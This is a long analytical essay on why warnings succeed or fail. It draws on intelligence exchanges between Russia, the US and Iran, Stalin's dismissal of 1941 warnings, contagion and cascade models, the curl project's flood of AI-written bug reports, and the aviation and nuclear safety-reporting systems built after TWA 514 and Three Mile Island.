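In December 2017, Russia's FSB acted on an American tip about planned Islamic State attacks in St Petersburg and arrested suspects. The targets included Kazan Cathedral, according to The Daily Beast's *CIA Kept Giving Intel to Russia, Got Nothing Back*. The FSB publicly credited the United States and Putin thanked President Trump, although relations were already bad and the United States had expelled dozens of Russian diplomats a year earlier. Russia acted on another American tip in 2019.

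Douglas London, a retired CIA officer who took part in the 2017 exchange, told RFE/RL that it gave a misleading picture of the relationship. During the same US administration, he sent analysts to Moscow to explain the threat from Central Asians who had joined Islamic State. By his account in the Financial Times, the Russians accused the United States of supporting the group and handed over a list of terrorism suspects, all of them exiled dissidents. London is not neutral, but if his account is accurate, Russia rejected a general briefing and acted on a tip about a particular plot, although both came from the same source. The Kremlin said the 2017 tip had contained enough information to find the suspects.

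The United States has also had to decide how seriously to take Russian warnings. In March 2011, the FSB wrote to the FBI about Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen living near Boston. The letter said he followed radical Islam and was preparing to travel to Russia to join underground groups in Dagestan and Chechnya. Two years later he and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon, killing three people and injuring more than 200. The Inspectors General (2014) of four US agencies and departments traced how officials had handled the letter.

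The FSB supplied Tsarnaev's contact details but gave two wrong dates of birth. An FBI agent searched databases and interviewed Tsarnaev and his parents, but did not try to find out whether he planned to go to Russia. The FBI found no link to terrorism and closed its inquiry in June. It wrote to the FSB twice asking for more information, and investigators later found no sign that the FSB replied before the bombing. In September, the FSB sent the CIA essentially the same information, and American officials put Tsarnaev on a watchlist.

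In January 2012, Tsarnaev flew to Russia, as the FSB had predicted. A customs officer probably told the FBI agent about the trip, perhaps in person or on a sticky note, but the FBI did not reopen the case. The agent later said that knowing about the trip would not have changed his actions, but his supervisor said that he himself would probably have reopened the case.

American officials had reason to be wary of such letters. A senior State Department official said in The Moscow Times' *U.S., Russian Spies' 'Trust Deficit' May Have Clouded Boston Case* (2013) that the Russians "typically file spurious requests on people that are not really terrorists". Russian lists mixed militants with dissidents and human rights activists. But the former diplomat Strobe Talbott told the same newspaper that many Russian warnings had been valid.

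This case is weaker evidence of dismissal than it first appears. The FBI investigated and asked for more evidence, as a recipient should when it half-trusts a source. Russia held back details from its wiretaps until after the bombing, according to WBUR (2014). The letter also described a danger to Russia, and people who read it as a forecast of an attack in Boston do so with hindsight. The Inspectors General found that the FBI's initial judgements were within its discretion, but that the 2012 trip warranted further investigation.

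### Kerman and a warning from a friend

On 3 January 2024, two suicide bombers killed about 95 people in Kerman, Iran, at a ceremony for General Qasem Soleimani, whom an American drone had killed in 2020. A US official told the Associated Press that the United States had privately warned Iran beforehand under the duty to warn (*US warned Iran that ISIS-K was preparing attack*, 2024). Iran International's *Iran Ignored US Warnings Of Impending ISIS Attack* (2024) dates the warning to more than a week before the bombing.

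The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. Iran denied the report of a warning, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, January 26, 2024* (2024). American officials told the Post that the information was specific enough that it might have helped Iran stop the bombers, but nobody has published the message. Iranian officials may have dismissed it, tried to act on it and failed, or never passed it to the people who needed it.

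After the bombing, Iran arrested 35 people, some of whom described plans for a large operation in Russia. Reuters' *Iran alerted Russia to security threat before Moscow attack* (2024) reports that Iran told Moscow about this days before the Crocus attack, but did not know the exact time or target. Russia had much less reason to suspect Iran's motives than America's. The two warnings were also independent, because Iran's came from interrogations and America's from intercepted communications among militants. As in the earlier calculation with two unknown water companies, receiving both should have raised Moscow's estimate of the danger considerably. It is not publicly known whether anyone there compared them.

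Russian officials may themselves have been worried. Chance and Lau, in *Russia's security services knew of ISIS threat before concert attack*, describe documents obtained by the Dossier Center, an investigative group backed by an exiled critic of the Kremlin. The documents suggest that members of Russia's Security Council learned a few days before the attack that Tajik citizens might take part in terrorism in Russia. The four men later charged with the shooting were from Tajikistan. If the documents are genuine, distrust of foreigners cannot fully explain the failure.

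### Stalin's warnings in 1941

Stalin had received months of warnings from Britain, the United States and his own spies before Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941. On 3 April, Winston Churchill wrote to him that Germany had begun moving three tank divisions from Romania to southern Poland when Yugoslavia seemed to be under its control, but had reversed the order after a coup there. Churchill left Stalin to work out what this meant. He attributed the news to a "trusted agent", although it came from decoded German messages. The British ambassador, Stafford Cripps, had just sent a longer warning and thought Churchill's would weaken it, so he did not pass on Churchill's message until 19 April.

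Stalin was right to suspect that Britain wanted to draw him into its war, but its warning was still true. Britain was fighting Germany without another great power on its side and would have gained a great deal from Soviet help. The day before Cripps delivered Churchill's message, he had hinted to the Soviet government that Britain might make peace with Germany if the war dragged on. In May, Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess flew to Scotland, which made a secret deal look more plausible.

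Stalin also dismissed warnings from his own agents, which suspicion of Britain does not explain. Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for the Soviet Union, had excellent contacts in the German embassy. In May he reported that war might begin at the end of the month, and on 1 June he reported that the attack would come around 15 June. Both dates passed without an attack. When another agent reported from the German air ministry in mid-June that preparations were complete, Stalin wrote an obscene note calling him a "disinformer".

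Stalin believed that Hitler would not start a war in the east before defeating Britain, and that he would make demands before attacking. German deception encouraged this belief. Troops near the border could be there to put pressure on Moscow or to rest before an invasion of Britain, so even accurate reports of their movements did not prove Stalin wrong. In March, the head of Soviet military intelligence, Filipp Golikov, sent Stalin a summary that included fairly accurate accounts of German plans, but concluded that rumours of war that spring were probably British or German disinformation. Stalin had ordered the execution of several of Golikov's predecessors, so Golikov had reason to fear for his life.

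Stalin also feared that preparing for an attack could provoke one. A leader who partly believes a warning may still wait if moving troops to the border might itself start a war. On the night before the invasion, Stalin finally approved an alert, but still instructed commanders not to respond to provocations. Fear of provocation can explain why he avoided large troop movements, but not why he left so many aircraft lined up on exposed airfields.

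### European doubts about Ukraine in 2022

Some allies have also doubted American warnings. From late 2021, the United States told its allies that Russia was preparing a full invasion of Ukraine, and it made some of its intelligence public. Britain agreed, but France and Germany were more sceptical. When Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv and had to leave by road.

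Many commentators blame the Iraq war for doubts about American warnings on Russia in 2022. In 2003, the United States and Britain justified invading Iraq with claims about weapons of mass destruction that proved false, and France and Germany opposed the war. In February 2022, an American reporter who asked the State Department for evidence of a Russian plot mentioned Iraq and the unexpectedly fast fall of Kabul in 2021. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, answered such doubts by saying that officials had used intelligence to start a war in Iraq, but this time were trying to prevent one.

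Sullivan's distinction makes sense because the claims in 2003 supported a war that the US government wanted, while a false alarm in 2022 would have embarrassed Washington and damaged Ukraine's economy. But even if the government had good intentions, analysts who had been wrong about Iraq could be wrong again.

Iraq explains only part of the disagreement. Britain had made the same false claims in 2003, and Poland had sent troops to Iraq, but both took the 2022 warnings seriously. France's military chief, Thierry Burkhard, gave a different reason soon after the invasion. He said French intelligence had expected conquering Ukraine to bring Russia such heavy losses that Moscow would choose another option. The French were right about the losses, but they assumed that Putin expected them too.

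Commercial satellites had photographed Russian troops near Ukraine's border, so the allies could believe that the troops were there without trusting Washington. The allies disagreed about Putin's intentions, which photographs could not show. The most persuasive evidence of those intentions presumably came from secret sources that the United States was reluctant to reveal, even to friends.

### Testing the explanations

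The usual explanations for dismissed warnings are that the government suspected the source's motives, the source had been wrong before, the warning conflicted with the government's own theory, or it lacked detail. The table leaves out Kerman because Iran's response is unknown.

| Warning | Response | Suspected motive | Earlier errors | Conflicting theory | Missing detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
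| Britain to Stalin, 1941 | Almost none | Strong | Other predicted dates had passed | Hitler would defeat Britain first | Date |
| Sorge to Stalin, 1941 | Almost none | Weaker | His first dates passed | Same | Plans changed, so dates were uncertain |
| Russia to the US, 2011 | Investigation, then closure | Some | Tips about dissidents | None evident | Any plot against the US |
| US to Russia, 2017 | Arrests | Some | None evident | None evident | Little |
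| US to France and Germany, 2021–22 | Doubt | Some | Iraq, Kabul | War would cost Russia too much | Evidence of intentions |
| US to Russia, 2024 | Brief precautions | Strong | 48 hours passed quietly | Ukraine was the main enemy | Probably the attackers' names |
| Iran to Russia, 2024 | None visible | Weak | None evident | Same | Time and target |

Suspicion of the sender's motives made several of these warnings less effective, but it does not alone explain why some succeeded and others failed. Russia distrusted the United States in 2017 but still made arrests after its warning. It had little reason to distrust Iran in 2024, yet Iran's warning did not prevent the Crocus attack. Suspicion may still have been decisive in 2024, because relations with Washington were far worse than in 2017.

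A source's earlier errors matter most when the new warning resembles them. American agencies had seen Russia label dissidents as terrorists, so a Russian letter about a Chechen emigrant deserved some scepticism. A predicted date that passes without an attack is weaker evidence against a source, because the source may have reported the plan accurately before the attackers postponed it. Germany originally planned to invade the Soviet Union in May 1941, but the campaign in the Balkans and other difficulties delayed the invasion.

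The idea that leaders dismiss warnings that conflict with a theory they already hold fits the cases of 1941, 2022 and 2024, and it explains why Stalin dismissed British and Soviet sources alike. It is also the easiest explanation to invent afterwards, since every leader has some theory to blame. In March 2024, such a theory did not stop the FSB from acting against the synagogue plotters. A leader's priorities can still affect the response to a warning without changing what anyone believes. Galeotti told the Financial Times that the FSB knew of the threat from Islamic State, but that the Kremlin put Ukraine and the domestic opposition first.

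Detail helps most when the recipient can act on it. The 2017 tip let the FSB find the suspects, and the 2024 warning let it guard a building. The 2011 letter named a man but gave the FBI no evidence of a crime in America. Even precise warnings can fail, however. The FSB had the building's name two weeks before the attack but apparently did not keep up the extra protection.

These cases are famous mostly because something went wrong, so they cannot show which explanation is most common. *Warning about war* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2020) compares more systematically how the United States, Britain, Germany and three international organisations responded to warnings about conflicts in Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. It includes journalists and aid organisations as well as spies and diplomats, and treats each warning as an attempt to persuade someone.

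Meyer's study explains the success of warnings by the kind of conflict, the political context and the relationship between source and recipient. Meyer began it suspecting that other researchers had overestimated the quality of warnings and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), the study challenges accounts that mainly blame leaders for being unwilling to listen. This challenge fits Boston better than Barbarossa, the German invasion of 1941, about which Stalin had many detailed reports from sources with different motives. The study's cases are about whether outside governments would help prevent a conflict, while Stalin and Putin received warnings of attacks on their own countries, so the same factors may carry different weight.

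A warning can also partly succeed. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, argues that analysts should place warnings on a scale from full success to complete failure. The March 2024 message would fall somewhere in the middle. It may have helped prevent an attack on a synagogue, and it prompted some precautions at Crocus that did not last.

The United States warned Russia again in 2026. On 31 October, its Moscow embassy announced a "credible threat of a mass casualty event" that day at Tsaritsyno, a palace and park in the city. IBTimes UK's *Moscow Terror Threat* cites Russian reports that the FSB acknowledged the American information and said it was taking action. This alert gave an exact place and day, and Russia's reported response was much less hostile than Putin's in 2024. The report mentions no confirmed attack or suspect, which is consistent with either a foiled plot or no plot at all.

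## How do warnings spread, stall or change as they pass between organisations?

Many warnings pass through several people or organisations before they reach someone who can act, and any of these intermediaries may drop or change them. For example, a Russian security officer who received an American tip in 2024 had to decide both whether it was true and whether to vouch for it to his superiors.

### Why recipients keep warnings they believe

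Anyone who forwards a warning becomes its source for the next recipient and shares the blame if it is false. Suppose the water regulator hears about the faulty pump from the company it knows well and raises its estimate of the chance of danger to 14%. If the harm is again 20 times as large as the burden of acting, the regulator should act on anything above 5%, so it tells plants in its own country to go back to the old software. If telling regulators abroad would lose it 1 unit of reputation for a false alarm and gain it 3 for a true warning, forwarding helps its reputation on average only when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The regulator therefore keeps quiet, although foreign regulators would also act on anything above 5% and would want to know.

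Fear of being blamed for silence has the opposite effect. If the regulator would lose another 36 units for withholding a true warning, forwarding is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + 3 + 36), or 2.5%. The regulator would then forward a warning from a single unknown company, even though that warning raises the chance of danger to only about 3%, too low for the regulator itself to act on. If every agency did this, they would overwhelm one another with reports that none of them thought worth acting on.

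The regulator risks less of its reputation if it forwards the warning as "one company, about 14%". As with the frost forecasts, a probability that low does not look wrong when nothing happens.

### When one report is not enough

In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, the sociologists Centola and Macy (2007) distinguish two ways things spread. In a *simple contagion*, contact with one source is enough. People can catch a cold from one person, and someone who hears a football score once can repeat it. A *complex contagion* spreads only to people who have heard from at least two different sources, and repeats from the same source don't count. One reason is credibility. People often want several confirmations of a surprising story before they repeat it, especially if they heard it from a distant acquaintance.

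This difference affects which links between organisations are useful. For example, 100 organisations might form a ring, each in contact with its two nearest neighbours on each side. Organisations 1 and 2 discover a danger, and every other organisation acts and passes the warning on after hearing from two others. Number 3 hears from both 1 and 2, so it acts in the first round. Number 4 then hears from 2 and 3, and so on. The same happens in the other direction, starting with number 100 in the first round. Two more organisations act in each round, so the other 98 have all acted after 49 rounds. If one report were enough, it would take 25 rounds.

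Adding a link between organisation 1 and organisation 51, on the far side of the ring, speeds up the warning only if organisations act on a single report. In that case, 51 acts in the first round and starts warning its own neighbours, and everyone has acted after 13 rounds instead of 25. If organisations need two reports, the warning still takes 49 rounds, because 51 has only one report and its neighbours have heard nothing that could confirm it.

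If organisations need two reports to be convinced, it takes three long links to start a second spread on the far side of the network, two to convince one distant organisation and a third to help it convince a neighbour. If they wait for *a* reports, the number of links is *a*(*a* + 1)/2, which is six for three reports and ten for four. Long links can even hinder the spread if organisations give up nearby contacts to make them. One missing local link can stop the warning in that direction, so that it has to travel round the other way, and two gaps can cut off everyone between them.

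These results depend on nobody ever acting on a single report. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) allowed for rare exceptions in simulated networks of 1,000 members with about four contacts each. They compared a ring of local links with a network in which random links replaced half of the local ones. The contagion spread faster with the random links once members had more than a 0.74% chance per round of acting on one report. In *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024) varied both the chance of acting on too few reports and the chance of acting on enough. Even under the conditions that most favoured tightly knit networks, these beat random ones by a 5% margin in only 22% of the combinations.

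Tightly knit networks did better mainly when people almost never acted before receiving enough reports and almost always acted once they had. Individuals are rarely that rigid, but organisations' rules sometimes require them to be. If an agency may not issue an alert until a second laboratory confirms the finding, one contact abroad is of little use unless that contact can also direct the agency to a second laboratory.

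Reports in the ring are also not independent of each other, unlike those from the two unknown water companies. By the time organisation 40 acts, it may believe that dozens of others have checked the danger, when only organisations 1 and 2 did.

### Why organisations copy one another's silence

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch described *information cascades*, in which people reasonably ignore their own evidence because of what others have done. Suppose a danger has a 50% chance of being real, and acting is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%. Agencies check it one after another. Each check is right 70% of the time, and each agency can see what earlier agencies did but not what their checks found.

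If the danger is real but the first two checks miss it, the first two agencies do nothing. Even if the third agency's check finds the danger, two checks against one leave only a 30% chance that it is real, so the third agency does nothing either. Every later agency is in the same position, even if all of their checks find the danger. The first two checks both miss a real danger 9% of the time. If they disagree, the next two agencies start afresh, and overall about 16% of real dangers end with everyone doing nothing. If 100 agencies pooled their checks instead, the majority would almost never be wrong.

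A cascade can start even more easily when the danger is rare. Suppose the agencies initially put the chance of danger at 3%, as they might after a warning from one unknown company, and should act only above 5%. An agency whose check finds the danger raises its estimate to about 7% and acts. But if a second agency finds the danger after seeing the first do nothing, the first agency's inaction offsets that finding, so the second agency's estimate returns to 3% and it does nothing too. When the danger is real, the first agency has a 30% chance of mistakenly dismissing it, and that one mistake is enough to stop all the agencies from acting.

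In practice, agencies often see only that others have been silent. The others may have checked and found nothing, or they may never have looked, in which case their silence deserves no weight. Agencies could avoid much of this problem by publishing what they checked and found, as well as what they decided. When agencies copy one another's decisions, the resulting cascade rests on very few checks, so a little new evidence can overturn it.

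Experiments suggest that people also spread reassurance more readily than alarm. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, players who might face a "disaster" could send their neighbours "safe" or "danger" signals. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when they were false. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, groups played repeatedly. When a disaster was coming, false safe signals spread further than true warnings in the first round, but the warnings spread further in later rounds. Practice seems to help, but governments have had no practice with new kinds of danger.

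### What people lose and add along the way

Warnings may change as they spread. Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015) studied this in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, using 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read six articles with different views of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical, and then discussed the chemical with the second person, who talked to the third, and so on.

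In a typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces of information. Thirteen reached the second person's conversation and three reached the end, all of them distorted. People along the way added seven new pieces, two of which survived. Across all the chains, many pieces disappeared in the first two steps, and after that each remaining piece had about a 20% chance of disappearing at every step.

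The chains also diverged from one another. On average, 53% of what the first person in one chain mentioned was not mentioned by the first person in another, and by the tenth person this had risen to 87%. A ministry that hears about one danger by two routes might therefore mistake it for two different dangers.

Negative statements survived better than positive ones. Moussaïd and colleagues' fitted curves imply that by the tenth person, the number of negative statements had fallen to about 24% of its starting level, and the number of positive ones to 11%. Speakers also tended to adjust the message to their own views. Those who thought triclosan was dangerous passed on more of the bad news, although this tendency was weak. Listeners' views moved towards the tone of what they heard. In computer simulations based on these results, chains of like-minded people ended up with the view they had started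 with, whatever the original message. A warning that passes through several sceptical offices could become more reassuring in the same way.

Organisations can avoid some of these losses by forwarding the original document. *Bad News Has Wings* (Jagiello and Hills, 2018) reports a similar test, in which 154 people passed written messages about nuclear energy or food additives along 14 chains. At the sixth position, one person saw only the previous message, while another also read the balanced articles from the start of the chain. The rate of distortion was 61% without the articles and 20% with them. The share of negative statements was not significantly lower with the articles, but with only seven chains for each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. People who knew more about the topic passed on fewer negative statements.

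These findings seem to conflict with those from the games in which reassurance spread faster. This may be because people in the chains had to pass something on, while the players could choose whether to send a signal. People may hesitate to raise an alarm but exaggerate the danger once everyone is discussing it. All the participants were volunteers with little at stake, and officials in an emergency may behave differently. *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception* reports a later experiment on triclosan that supports the title's claim.

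### Forecasters with nobody to call

On 26 December 2004, an earthquake off the Indonesian island of Sumatra caused a tsunami that killed about 230,000 people around the Indian Ocean. The Pacific Tsunami Warning Center in Hawaii detected the earthquake within minutes. Fifteen minutes after it began, the centre told its contacts there was no threat to the Pacific. About fifty minutes later, a second bulletin mentioned a possible tsunami near the epicentre. The waves took roughly two hours to reach Sri Lanka and India.

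The Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system, and the forecasters had few established contacts in the countries at risk. To save people in Sri Lanka, they would have had to find, on a Sunday morning, an official there with the authority to clear the beaches. That official would also have needed a quick way to warn people along hundreds of kilometres of coast.

Better contacts alone would not have solved the problem, because the forecasters could have given only a weak warning in the first hour. They initially estimated the earthquake's magnitude at 8.0, but it was about 9.1 and released about 45 times as much energy. They also had almost no live sea-level readings from the Indian Ocean to confirm a wave. But the waves took many hours to reach Africa, and the news had spread by then. Kenyan officials cleared beaches, and only one person died in Kenya.

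Countries around the Indian Ocean set up their own warning system, which began working in 2006. Each country names an office that can receive warnings at any hour, so forecasters no longer have to look for someone to call during an emergency.

### Too many reports at curl

A published address can also fail if it receives more reports than anyone can check. curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has about 30 billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions, but only a small team maintains it. In April 2019 the project began paying people who reported security flaws. The scheme, which had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, ended on 31 January 2026, as curl's founder explained in a blog post (Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*).

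In 2025 the team confirmed fewer than 5% of reports as real vulnerabilities, down from more than 15% in earlier years. Many of the others were "AI slop", in which people had used language models to write plausible accounts of flaws that did not exist. With AI, reports took almost no effort to write, but the team still had to check them. The average reward was about $1,150, so even a report with a 1% chance of success was worth more than $11 to its sender.

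Payment alone cannot explain the increase, because other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Rails, saw no similar rise, according to Stenberg. Some people suggested charging a fee for each report, but Stenberg thought it would be hard to collect internationally and would discourage people who had found real flaws.

The number of reports fell after the payments stopped but soon rose again, and this time most reports were good. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another post by Stenberg, puts the confirmed share at about 15–16% and mentions the same trend at Firefox, the Linux kernel and other projects. The table roughly estimates the effect on the team for every 100 reports it received in 2024.

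| | Reports | Share confirmed | Real vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15% | 15 | 85 |
| 2025 | 225 | 5% | 11 | 214 |
| Spring 2026 | 450 | 15.5% | 70 | 380 |

Better reports therefore meant more work. The team had to fix about six times as many vulnerabilities as in 2025 and write a public advisory for each. It also had more reports to reject, many of which described real bugs that were not security problems. In May, Stenberg wrote that the team was under more pressure than ever.

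It is hard to tell how much ending the payments helped, because AI tools improved at the same time. They were already finding real flaws before the scheme closed. In his newsletter of 13 December 2025, Stenberg wrote that two of that week's six reports were clearly slop, but that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication. If the team had banned AI-assisted reports, it would have missed all three. By November 2026, according to Stenberg, slop had practically disappeared, and every recent vulnerability report had involved AI.

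AI tools still produce exaggerated reports. In June, an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, gave the team a list of 22 issues, and Stenberg reported that the team had confirmed one as a vulnerability. In November, an automated scanner run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities at once. The team confirmed five and found that another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the flaw it described. But an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner had found curl's first high-severity flaw since 2023. The team confirmed it within hours on 15 September and brought its next release forward by two weeks to fix it.

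The project has changed its triage several times to cope, and now uses a stricter definition of a vulnerability. Stenberg also asks reporters to begin with a short explanation in their own words and to include a script that triggers the flaw. AI tools can write such scripts easily, and a script lets the team check a claim without trusting a stranger.

The team accepted no vulnerability reports throughout July. Stenberg called this possibly the project's best decision in a long while, and the maintainers returned rested. But if someone had found September's flaw in July, they might have had to wait until August to report it.

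Since 26 October, the curl project has asked people to report minor flaws publicly and only serious ones in private. More people can now assess reports and write fixes, and organisations that use curl can learn of problems sooner. Attackers can also read the reports before most users have a fix. That risk seems reasonable for minor flaws, because the team could no longer keep up with the private queue. Someone could still post a serious flaw in public by mistake, but Stenberg considers this unlikely because reporters almost never understate how serious a flaw is.

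## What have industries done that made companies share warnings?

Airlines, nuclear operators and software companies have built permanent systems for collecting and sharing warnings, whereas small projects like curl have to take warnings as strangers send them. Airlines and nuclear operators built their systems only after accidents that someone had foreseen.

### TWA 514 and Three Mile Island

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines (TWA) Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, through cloud. The controller cleared the plane for the approach when it was 44 nautical miles away. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The plane hit Mount Weather in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

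Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident on the same approach. They reported it through a new anonymous scheme at United, which warned its other pilots and notified the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). TWA's pilots did not hear about the incident. According to *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), a newsletter of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, there was no accepted way to get such news to the rest of the industry quickly.

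The lack of a route for sharing warnings is only part of the explanation. United's warning had reached the FAA, which had the power to act on it. Accident investigators found that the agency had known for several years that pilots and controllers were confused about air traffic terms but had not resolved the problem, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *'Inadequacies and … a Misunderstanding'*.

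The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began on 28 March 1979, when a relief valve opened to release pressure and then failed to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. A gauge also made them think the system had too much water, so they cut the emergency cooling from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Part of the reactor core melted. According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the core would have survived the stuck valve if the operators had not reduced the emergency cooling.

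Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made the same mistake in September 1977. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. Davis-Besse was running at only 9% power, and its operators closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the incident did no serious harm. At least four people then tried to warn of the danger:

| Who | What they did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | Asked for clearer instructions to operators, 13 months before the accident | The request "fell between the cracks" |
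| An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | Pointed out in January 1978 that operators were likely to make this error | The NRC did not tell the plants |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company | Sent his analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978 | The company took nine months to reply and never told its customers |
| An NRC inspector | Raised the issue for five months, then went directly to two commissioners | They met him a week before the accident |

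These were recognizable as warnings at the time. An internal memo at Babcock & Wilcox stated that if an earlier incident were repeated at full power, fuel damage was possible and perhaps probable. The company's valves had stuck open nine times before Three Mile Island, and it had not told its customers. The commission found that plant owners and manufacturers often had a strong financial reason not to look for such problems, partly because nobody knew who would have to pay for the repairs.

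A clear letter to Three Mile Island might still have failed. At the plant's owner, analysts without nuclear training screened reports from other plants and sometimes took months to forward one to the right person. The training department then left reports unread for months more, and it held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The NRC did publish a description of the Davis-Besse incident, but under the heading "valve malfunction" and without mentioning that the operators had cut the cooling, so even a trainer who read it the day it arrived would have learned the wrong lesson.

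### How pilots came to report their own mistakes

In May 1975, the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report safety problems without fear of punishment. But pilots were reluctant to report to the FAA because it could suspend their licences. So in August the FAA agreed that the reports would go instead to NASA, which had aviation experts but no power over pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, with the FAA paying for it and NASA running it.

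It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an incident on a form, with their name and telephone number on a separate strip. Nobody has to take part.
2. NASA's analysts read the report. If it concerns a crime or an accident, they forward it to the authorities with the name attached.
3. For everything else, the analysts may telephone the reporter with questions. They then stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no record of the name.
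4. If the danger is urgent, they send an alert to the FAA, the airport or the manufacturer. Other reports go into a database, research papers and a monthly bulletin for pilots.
5. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, the pilot can show the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it imposes no fine or suspension. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have had no violation in the past five years.

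The last step gives people a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot who strayed from her assigned altitude thinks there is a 5% chance that the FAA will pursue her, and a suspension would cost her $10,000 in pay. The strip is then worth $500 to her, and writing the report takes perhaps half an hour. Free-riding is no longer attractive, because she gets the protection only if she files a report herself.

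In its first twenty years, the system processed more than 338,000 reports without breaching a reporter's confidentiality. It also issued more than 2,500 alerts, or about one for every 135 reports. Alerts near the end of that period covered a failed autopilot gyroscope in a Boeing 747 and confusing taxiway signs at an airport in Louisiana. NASA published these figures in an anniversary bulletin, where it also claimed that the system had "without any doubt" saved lives, which may well be true but can't be proved by counting reports and alerts.

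Report counts are a poor guide to danger. The system received an average of about 17,000 reports a year in its first two decades, but in March 1996 it received 2,568, a rate of almost 31,000 a year. The increase probably came because more people knew of the system and trusted it, not because flying had become almost twice as dangerous. The reward for reporting also skews what people report. A pilot has good reason to report an error that a controller saw on radar, but if nobody noticed the error, only conscience or a wish to help others would make her report it. Airline pilots sent 71% of that month's reports and controllers only 3%, but those shares are weak evidence of who makes more mistakes.

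ASRS collects warnings from individuals without needing their employers' consent. Getting companies to share took much longer. Since 2007, American airlines have pooled flight data and their own internal safety reports through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. Like the pilots before them, the airlines wanted to report to an organisation that could not fine them. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data, and the FAA has agreed not to use them to punish anyone.

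### The nuclear operators' institute

The Kemeny Commission recommended that the nuclear industry systematically collect and analyse operating experience from every plant and set up an international network to spread it quickly. The companies that ran America's reactors had already begun to do this. In 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that they fund and oversee.

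Plants send INPO data on their power output, the performance of their components and any unusual events. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), an INPO executive says that a plant can compare its reactors with one another and with the rest of the industry. INPO's staff pick out the events that could happen at other plants and send every plant a report with recommendations.

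INPO also checks whether plants act on these reports, which nobody did at Three Mile Island. Every few years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends weeks at each plant, watching people work. It writes up each serious shortcoming as an "area for improvement" and gives the plant an overall rating. The team's evaluations are private, but other companies' chief executives hear how each plant did. The executives must attend a meeting on the evaluations, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The chairman of one power company said he always knew what was going on at his nuclear plant but knew less about two of his coal-fired units.

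The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. After Three Mile Island, executives believed that another accident anywhere could close every reactor in the country. This is the case in the two-firm game described earlier where a rival's accident harms a firm more than sharing does. Sharing also carried little commercial risk because most American power companies had regional monopolies in 1979. A company that admitted to a faulty valve did not lose customers to the company in the next state.

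Insurance adds to the pressure. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires all reactor owners to contribute to compensation if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds that reactor's insurance. Devanney, who writes a blog about nuclear power, argues that the companies founded INPO when they belatedly realised that they were insuring one another. This probably exaggerates the law's role, because in 1979 each reactor's owner could owe at most $5 million for an accident, far less than losing the reactor would have cost. But insurers now consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a plant and what to charge, and Devanney says that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

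INPO has no legal power to shut a plant, and its private criticism does not always work. In March 1987, the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, to little effect. Early in 1988, with the plant still closed, INPO's president wrote a scathing letter to the board of the company that owned it, and the company's chief executive soon left. It is hard to know whether the letter would have had this effect without the NRC's order.

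Privacy makes companies more candid, but it also keeps the public from learning what INPO knows. Critical Mass, a campaign group, asked the NRC for its copies of INPO reports. INPO objected that its members would speak less freely if outsiders could read the reports. In 1992 a federal appeals court sided with the NRC, ruling that the government could withhold information that a company had supplied voluntarily and would not normally publish. People who live near a plant therefore have no right to see its INPO rating.

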